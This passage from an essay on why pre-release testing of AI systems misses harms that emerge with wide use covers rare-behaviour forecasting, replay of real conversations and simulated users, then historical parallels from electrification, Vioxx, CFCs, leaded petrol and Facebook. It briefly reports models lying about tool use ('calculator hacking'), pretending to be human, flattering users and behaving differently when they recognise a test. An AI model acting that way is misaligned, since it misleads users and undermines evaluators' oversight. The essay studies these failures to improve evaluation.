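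A tester could have measured the rate of one in 200 perfectly and still not have predicted this, because the clerk's reading changed only after the hospital had come to trust the system. More test letters would not have helped. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that much of the important behaviour of AI systems appears only after deployment. Failures can start in the data that feeds a model, in the software around it or in the way several systems fit together, and users change their behaviour in response to what the system produces, as the clerk did. They add that there are no good benchmarks for how people and AI work together. Their position paper does not measure what share of failures comes from these sources. The hospital could check its clerk by putting deliberate mistakes in the drafts, but only after the system was in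 place.

An organisation can miss some harms even when it monitors itself closely. Imagine a town with ten banks, each of which wrongly turns down 5% of sound applicants. If the banks make their mistakes independently, almost no sound applicant is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model in the same way, 5% of sound applicants can't get a loan anywhere in town. A tester who examined the model, or any one bank, would find the same 5% error rate in both cases.

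Bengio and colleagues describe a more general version of this danger. A small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. A tester may well find such a fault before release, but the damage depends on how many organisations rely on the model, which testing the model cannot measure.

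### Forecasting from small samples

Researchers have made the most progress on rarity. A request that a model normally refuses still has a small probability of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for every request in a test set and examine how it grows among the riskiest. In a set of 1,000 requests, the increase from the top 1% to the top 0.1% suggests how dangerous the top 0.001% will be, a level that about one request in 100,000 would reach. In practice, they fit a line to the ten riskiest requests on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend it.

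To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and made predictions from small subsets. Forecasts of the risk across 90,000 requests, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, but a developer who had seen no failures in 900 requests would otherwise have had little idea what to expect. The dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low. For the riskiest single request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

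The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue but could not check it at that scale. They also took the small and large sets of requests from the same source, while the kinds of questions real users ask change over time. As a technology spreads, new people bring new uses, and attackers adapt to what worked before.

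Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed in another way. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing even one such answer. However, they found that an innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a weak guide to the risk when millions of people phrase the request differently. Estimates for many requests together did predict the risk of new ones fairly well.

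Both methods require the tester to say in advance what counts as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. It builds on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. Likewise, if 12 kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 12 in 10,000.

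A developer would naturally keep checking this estimate and stop testing once it was low enough, but a developer who checks often enough will eventually see an estimate that is low by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. The guarantee holds only if the mix of tasks that users bring stays fixed and the developer knows that mix, or at least how it differs from the mix in the test. The bound also gives a trivial new failure the same weight as a catastrophic one. Developers can use it to decide how long to test for the uses that people have today, but diffusion changes those uses.

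### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can make more realistic tests from past conversations with users than it could by inventing them. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to use real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests new models with past ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model so that the researchers can check their predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations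 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). When they included smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%).

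Replay did less well against a much simpler baseline, which assumed that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final predictions after release but before they looked at the outcomes. Replay was more accurate than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but on average it was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need warning of these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

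The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, such as how tools respond. They estimate that without these differences, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Replay did reveal that calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, existed, when the researchers later ran their audit on a replay from before that release. The method seems well suited to faults that are visible in ordinary replies, like the flattery that a 2025 update brought to ChatGPT.

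Large samples can still miss rare failures. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies after release and calculated that they could rule out new misbehaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%, or some 20 cases in the sample. The 3/n rule would give 0.0004%, but it assumes that a tester recognises a failure from one example, whereas they assumed that an auditor would need at least ten to notice an unfamiliar pattern. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour at their threshold would happen nearly 29,000 times a day. They also say that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million (the chance is about 10%). OpenAI therefore recommends replay for problems that users will commonly meet, and keeps its traditional tests for rare and severe risks.

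Replay also only partly addresses the three reasons that depend on diffusion. The new model writes a single reply, so replay can't show how using the model changes people over time. The main study left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from companies that build on OpenAI's models, which is where one would look for organisations that depend on AI. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with another model imitating the tools. That model had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and other aids. A judging model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a developer that has an organisation's records can imitate its software quite well, but can't imitate a clerk there who has stopped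 reading carefully.

Past conversations do, however, reflect any diffusion that has already happened. If people have spent two years learning to rely on a chatbot, their messages will show it, and the next model will have to answer those messages. The sample needs to be recent, because use keeps changing. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this.

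Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, and they correctly picked the better of two models 64% of the time. OpenAI has since reported results on a "production-like distribution" of conversations, according to *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on a later release. In these results, GPT-5.5 pretended to be human more often than its predecessor and gave more overconfident answers. OpenAI thought errors by its graders might explain this and planned to investigate.

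### Simulated users

Testers can study how a model behaves over a whole conversation by having a second model play the user, as Anthropic does. Akpinar and colleagues used simulated users to study psychological risk. They could not observe harm directly, so they chose eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to it, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. For each behaviour, they generated 700 single messages and 300 longer conversations, in which the simulated user adapted to the chatbot's replies. They collected 47,062 usable replies, mostly from three current models, and checked each one for all eight behaviours.

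About 2.7% of these checks were positive. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke the behaviours, so this figure does not estimate how often real users meet them. The researchers also produced an automatic detector, which is more useful than the figure. It found about three-quarters of the examples that a human annotator had marked, and was right in 86% of the cases it flagged. It is mainly intended for monitoring after release, when a developer could add up the signals over many conversations with the same person. A developer could also run it on a new model before release and compare the count with that of the previous model.

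The longest of these simulated conversations had six turns. The main obstacle to longer ones is simulating the user realistically. A developer could run a year of daily chats with the real model in far less than a year, but would have to guess how a person changes after months of affectionate replies, and the result could be no better than that guess. Simulated users are therefore better suited to checking new models for known warning signs than to discovering harm from long exposure. Akpinar and colleagues chose their eight behaviours from earlier research and conceptual work, and did not measure how much harm any of them causes.

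## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread

Economists call a technology *general-purpose* when it is useful almost everywhere, keeps improving and leads people to invent other things to go with it. The premise that deep use of AI will come slowly is a generalisation from such technologies, above all electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from electric power (a dynamo is a generator) with that from computers.

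### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the electrification of American factories through the reports of engineers and managers of the time. In 1880 a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these "line shafts" to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in parallel rows. The shafts and belts overhead ran all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

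Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they just replaced the steam engine with a motor. In 1895, one basement motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. A survey of adoption that year would have counted the mill as electrified, although work on the weaving floor went on as before.

In the early 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a department that had no work and put up buildings that long shafts would have made impractical. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory, for example, had workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building.

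The last step was to give every machine its own motor. A few firms did this before 1900, but most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines. A motor that drives one machine must be large enough for that machine's heaviest load, whereas machines that share a motor rarely all need full power at the same time. Separate motors therefore often needed five to seven times as much total capacity as shared ones.

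| Arrangement | Main period | What turned the machines | Electric motors' share of drive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drive | Until about 1900 | One engine or water wheel, through long shafts | None before 1883 |
| Electric line shaft drive | 1880s and 1890s | A large motor, through the same long shafts | Under 5% in 1899 |
| Group drive | 1890s to the First World War | One motor and a short shaft for each group | 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 |
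| Unit drive | 1920s | One motor on each machine | 78% in 1929 |

The arrangements overlapped, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. The percentages also make electrification look more complete than it was, because they are shares of horsepower. If steam drove half the machines in an industry and the other half had their own motors with five times the usual capacity, motors would make up about five-sixths of the horsepower. Nobody collected figures on how factories arranged their power, so Devine uses debates in engineering journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electricity supply to date unit drive to the 1920s.

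### Why the gains waited for the redesign

Replacing steam engines with electric motors saved little money. Even group drive, in which one motor ran a group of machines, typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25%. Fuel was 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was about 1% of costs at most. The large gains came from rearranging the factory. A speaker at an engineering meeting in 1901 summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

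Unit drive let managers place machines in the order of the work rather than the order of the shafts, so workers carried materials shorter distances. With no belts overhead, cranes could move heavy parts through any room, and lamps and skylights could light it properly. Workers could control the speed of each machine better, and a breakdown stopped only one machine.

Manufacturers knew most of this by about 1904, but unit drive still took until the 1920s to spread. Few wanted to scrap shafts and engines that still worked, so most of the change came when manufacturers built new plants. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909 factories still generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power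 for 57% of it from utilities. Many owners also needed help to use motors well, and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering free.

The productivity figures that Devine reproduces fit this account. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% between 1919 and 1929, when unit drive became common. Timing alone can't show how much of the rise came from motors, since much else changed in the 1920s. Some of the engineers who praised unit drive worked for companies that sold it, but they were describing factories they knew, and their reasons are specific enough to be credible.

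The history supports the claim that early tests cannot detect some effects of a technology. An engineer in 1885 could measure how much power a motor drew and how hot it ran, but could not have tested the factory of 1925, because most of its machine tools did not exist yet. Other effects did not depend on redesigning the factory. Early motors gave off sparks, so they were a fire hazard in the lint-filled air of a textile mill from the day they were installed.

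### The S-curve and its growth rate

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. A few people start, the number rises quickly as others copy them, and growth slows when only the reluctant are left. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the use of this curve in economics to Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of how American farmers took up hybrid corn. Its usual mathematical form is the *logistic curve*. If everyone adopts in the end, the share s of adopters in year t is

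s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches 50% and b is the growth rate. The odds of adoption, s/(1 − s), grow at the constant rate b. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so

time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 ÷ b

For electric motors, the odds were 0.33 in 1909 (25% of capacity) and 3.55 in 1929 (78%), so they rose by a factor of 10.6 in 20 years:

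b = ln(10.6) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.118, which gives 4.39 ÷ 0.118 ≈ 37 years

This curve predicts that motors had a 52% share in 1919, close to the actual 53%, but it also predicts 9% in 1899, when the actual share was under 5%. A curve through 1899 and 1929 gives at most 31 years for the rise from 10% to 90%. The rise therefore took between 30 and 40 years, or would have if growth had continued on the same path after 1929. The formula leaves out the roughly 20 years, from 1883 to the early 1900s, that motors took to reach 10%.

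The formula has two limits as a forecasting tool. First, the forecaster has to guess where adoption will stop, and early data help little, because at 1% adoption a technology that will stall at 20% looks much like one that will reach everybody. Second, the curve describes how many people use a technology, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the amount of use does not follow a logistic curve. The share of households with a telephone can't pass 100%, for example, but the number of calls they make can keep growing.

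### Arrival and depth of use

Electrification is only one technology in one country, but Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. The average lag between invention and adoption in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) put the average at 45.

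These lags are estimates from a model rather than records of first purchases. When a technology is new to a country, its use grows steeply and then flattens, so the bend in the curve indicates roughly when the country started. The method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often fails. Only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave usable results, and in nearly a third the model put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

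Comin and Hobijn also found that adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented a decade later. Lags shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend is not due to computers alone.

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured arrival and use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after it was invented. They also compared how intensively countries used each technology once they had it, after allowing for differences in income. The table gives some of their results, with logarithms converted into percentages.

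| Technology | Invented | Average lag to arrival | Intensity of use in the average country, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The internet arrived about eight times as fast as electricity, but the average country was no closer to Western levels of use. Over the two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. A technology's rapid arrival is therefore poor evidence that heavy use will soon follow. But these figures compare countries, and a gap between Nigeria and France may persist for reasons that have little to do with how fast a French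 hospital reorganises to use a new technology.

Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extended this work in 2026 to 31 technologies. They found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. They also found that developing economies had overtaken advanced ones in the intensity of 4G use, reaching 135% of the advanced level. But their data on mobile networks count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so both 4G figures measure availability rather than use.

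The measured lags also depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues give electric cars a lag of 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and solar power a lag of 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954. AI's diffusion would look very slow if counted from the neural networks of the 1950s and very fast if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Diffusion itself starts only at release, and much of the historical delay came earlier. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average from discovery to regulatory approval. Genetically modified cotton then covered 80% of cotton land in the United States in roughly ten years and in South Africa in five.

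All these averages describe technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri started with 104 technologies and kept the 25 with good data from both rich and poor countries, which excludes inventions that failed or stayed in a niche. The averages suggest how long AI might take if it spreads as widely as the telephone did, but not whether it will spread that widely.

### Why productivity can fall first

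Reorganising around a new technology costs firms money before it brings returns. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the technology's early years and overstate it later.

Suppose 100 workers in a factory make 100 units a week. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work on a new layout and on training. Output drops to 90, and measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics include the ten workers' hours but not the value of what they are building. Then all 100 go back to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%. This exaggerates the improvement, because the factory never lost its ability to make 100 units, and part of the new output is the return on two years of unrecorded work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like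 a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) use share prices to estimate the value of such unrecorded work. If a company's market value rises by more than it has spent on recorded assets, they attribute the difference to the training, new procedures and similar work that accompanied the spending. After counting this work for computer hardware and software, they calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. This estimate is only as reliable as the share prices, which also rise when investors are too optimistic or when a company gains market power.

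McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, they found that productivity initially fell in factories that adopted AI. They attribute the losses to real disruption and not just to faulty measurement, because unfinished goods piled up while the factories bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. The data predate ChatGPT, and a factory that installs robots has to change more of its operations than an office that subscribes to a chatbot.

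The J-curve is a theory about output, but it also affects how to look for harm. Flat productivity means either that firms are ignoring a technology or that they are reorganizing their work around it. Staff lose old skills and managers drop old checks during that reorganization, so an economist who waits for productivity to rise before studying those firms will start after these changes have happened.

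### What carries over to software

Several of the obstacles that delayed unit drive hardly apply to a chatbot, since nobody has to tear out shafts, put up a new building or wait for a power station to use one. WIPO similarly distinguishes technologies that run on existing infrastructure, such as language models on the internet, from those that need a new network, such as electric cars. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AI will take 30 to 40 years to spread because the electric motor did, especially as adoption lags have long been getting shorter.

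The remaining obstacles are in how people work. A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot but keeps its old procedures resembles the Taftville mill, which had a new source of power but kept its old process. The firm still has to find out which work to rearrange, and software made for the old process may get in the way, as lathes made for belts did. None of the historical studies isolates how long this rearrangement takes when the equipment is cheap and already in place. The electrification figures can't show this because owners were replacing buildings, machines and habits at the same time.

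None of these researchers measure harm. Their figures on horsepower, ships, telephones and output show that deep use has usually come long after first use, but not how much harm came with each stage.

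## When the harms of earlier technologies were recognised

Medicines have the best records of when people discovered a harm, because companies must test them on patients before sale and regulators track them afterwards.

### New medicines after approval

To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the benefits outweigh the known risks. Most of the main trials behind these decisions enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news service. Six months is short for a drug that people may take for decades, but far longer than the 16-hour trial of Mythos 5.2.

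Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and FDA safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the medicines (32%) had had at least one of these events. For those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter it was six years or more.

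Most of the 123 events were much milder than a withdrawal: 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications, and only three were withdrawals. Nearly one in three new medicines had a risk that the FDA later thought worth announcing, but only about one in 74 was withdrawn because of such a risk.

Some groups of medicines did worse. Events were about 3.8 times as frequent among drugs for psychiatric illness, and 2.2 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA gave accelerated approval based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. They were also 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline. Perhaps reviewers rushed these decisions, or perhaps they needed all the available time because the data were doubtful. The second explanation fits better with the finding that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of events.

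More recent figures for accelerated approval are higher, but they include more kinds of safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added ordinary warnings to the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six drugs got a boxed warning and two left the market.

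The median of 4.2 years is the time until the FDA acted. It includes the time it took for the harm to occur, for researchers to establish it and for officials to decide. Separating these requires the history of a particular drug.

### Vioxx

Merck, an American drug company, designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve arthritis pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Some 20 million Americans had reportedly taken it by then. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) records a hearing held seven weeks after the withdrawal, at which both critics and defenders of the FDA testified.

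When the FDA approved Vioxx, it had evidence from 58 Merck studies with 5,771 patients, of whom 3,629 took the drug, according to Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington. Most took it only briefly, and about 750 took one of the two lower doses for more than a year. Many of the studies excluded patients on aspirin, which doctors prescribe to people at risk of heart attacks, so the studies provided the least evidence about the patients most at risk. Yet many people with arthritis also have heart disease. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 69% of older patients on arthritis medicines in Western Australia in 2000 also took medicines for heart and circulatory disease.

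Even so, there were hints before approval. The FDA's reviewer noticed that in six-week trials, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but this is weak evidence, because if the drug had no effect, at most one of the 13 events would still fall in the placebo group about 23% of the time. The reviewer wrote that only a larger database could settle the matter.

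Merck had other reasons to investigate Vioxx's heart risks more closely. In 1996 its scientists expected patients on Vioxx to have more heart attacks than patients on older painkillers, because the older drugs slightly reduce clotting. By April 1998 they also knew of evidence that drugs like Vioxx suppress a substance that keeps blood from clotting, which meant Vioxx might itself be harmful.

The first strong evidence came from a trial called VIGOR, which Merck had started in January 1999, four months before approval, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. About 8,000 patients took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, for eight months on average. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but patients taking it had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 person-years, compared with 0.15 for those on naproxen. Psaty calculated that if 1,000 such patients took Vioxx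 for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach problems and six more heart attacks than if they took naproxen.

Merck replied that naproxen had protected the comparison group. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, but Merck's scientists had earlier estimated that aspirin prevented only 25 to 30%. Mukherjee (2001) compared the Vioxx patients in VIGOR with placebo groups in other trials and found that they too had a higher rate of heart attacks (0.74% a year against 0.52%). That comparison could not settle the argument either, because different trials enrol different kinds of patients. The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 but did not change the label until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck.

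Merck stopped selling Vioxx after a trial revealed the drug's risks by accident. The trial, called APPROVe, was testing whether Vioxx prevents growths in the bowel, and had about 2,600 patients. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo, and over the whole trial their rate was 2.25 times as high. Sandra Kweder of the FDA told the Senate Finance Committee that the finding was due to the agency's vigilance, because it had required Merck to monitor heart risks in its long trials. Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist who had once advised Merck, called the finding a lucky break, because nobody had designed the trial to look for such a risk.

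Experts still disagree about when the evidence became good enough. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, in an Australian medical journal, argues that there was no conclusive evidence from large enough trials until APPROVe. But Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, and by June 2001 the combined data showed a 35% higher risk of death or a clotting event, at the edge of statistical significance. MDedge reports that six of the 30 trials came to light only through lawsuits, and that Ross and all his co-authors had consulted for people suing Merck. No outsider could have done this analysis in 2001, because Merck had not published all the data.

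Widespread use increased the harm without making it apparent. David Graham, an FDA scientist, applied the risks found in the two big trials to American prescriptions and estimated between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths, or roughly one for every 140 to 230 users. His more conservative estimate, from patient records in California, was nearly 28,000. Even with that many cases, a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

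Researchers who looked systematically at patient records could have seen the pattern sooner. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, examined British general practice records for 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In one analysis, they compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with their earlier use. This gave a clear warning with only two years of data, while a more conventional comparison with other Vioxx users needed three.

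The two-year figure is probably optimistic. Moslemzadeh and colleagues already knew which illness to look for. Also, more people take a new drug each month, so recent use tends to be more common than earlier use whether or not the drug is dangerous. They estimated a fourfold risk from the first two years, but a 1.8-fold risk over the whole period.

Vioxx therefore supports the claim about slow diffusion less than it seems to. By Psaty's account, the results of the VIGOR trial were available in December 1999, seven months after approval and well before anyone could have learned the same from mass use. The trial was already under way when Vioxx was released, and it could have been done before then. Psaty thinks the FDA might not have approved the drug if it had had the results.

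### Two inventions of Thomas Midgley

Thomas Midgley, an engineer who worked for General Motors, developed both leaded petrol and the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators. The refrigerants of the 1920s could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a CFC in front of an audience of chemists and breathed it out over a candle, which went out. The demonstration correctly indicated that the gas would not poison users or catch fire.

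CFCs from millions of refrigerators and spray cans do their harm in the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. A tester could have watched refrigerator owners for 50 years without finding anything, since no single refrigerator did measurable damage. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency report on this case and 13 others, dates the first clear warning to 1974. It classes ozone damage before then as a "surprise", meaning that nobody knew what the danger was, let alone how likely it was.

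A harm that depends on scale can be forecast if somebody understands the mechanism, sometimes even before the technology exists at scale. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts that the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) describes a research programme that the American government sponsored after Paul Crutzen and others warned in the early 1970s that nitrogen compounds could damage the ozone layer. The programme studied what a large fleet of supersonic airliners would do to the stratosphere, although no such fleet existed.

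The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit production. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, credits this action with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. But Joe Farman, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, put the outcome down to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

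Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. Midgley had found that a lead compound stops engines from knocking, and doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison. In 1922 a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that exhaust would spread lead dust along busy roads. Sales began in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died of lead poisoning, and the following year the sellers suspended sales while an official committee investigated.

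The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months and found no grounds for a ban. It also said longer exposure might cause disease, and asked for further studies. Sales resumed in 1926, but the government did not carry out those studies. For the next four decades, the companies that sold leaded petrol paid for most of the research on it.

*Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels*, published by Herbert Needleman and colleagues in 1979, measured the lead in schoolchildren's shed milk teeth. The children with the most lead scored lower on intelligence tests and behaved worse in class, though none of them had obvious symptoms of poisoning. By then American regulators had begun to reduce the lead in petrol, and Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The final ban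 on leaded petrol for road vehicles came in 1996. Although lead spread with traffic, officials in 1926 could have ordered the longer studies that their own committee wanted.

### Cars and Facebook

It was obvious without a study that cars kill people. A taxi killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899, and about 13,000 Americans died in traffic in 1921. Between 1921 and 1966, deaths per 100 million miles fell from 24 to 5.5, but annual deaths rose to about 51,000 because Americans drove about 17 times as far.

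A test of a single car measures something closer to the first number than to the second. But road deaths were never hidden, and diffusion does not explain why protection took so long. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after opposition from the industry. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans in one poll opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Belts have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year.

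Facebook is a harder case because people still dispute whether it does harm. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college and admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used this gradual rollout as an experiment. They combined the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook with a regular national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. For example, if symptoms rose by three points in the first group and one point in the second, they would attribute two points to Facebook.

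Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the median to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. They estimated that this was around a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students with longer exposure were affected more, and the pattern of answers suggested that comparing themselves with others was part of the reason.

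The design is strong, but it assumes that the colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. Facebook in 2005 also had no news feed or phone app. Results from other methods are mixed. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, which raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. Neither result contradicts the college study. The first is a correlation across individuals, which can't separate cause from effect. In the second, people who left Facebook still lived among people who used it, whereas the rollout changed a whole campus at once.

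Detecting an effect of this size would take about 2,200 students with Facebook and 2,200 without, if researchers could assign students individually. Facebook had a million users by the end of 2004. The surveys that Braghieri and colleagues used were complete more than ten years before they published, so researchers could have done the study without waiting for social media to spread further.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

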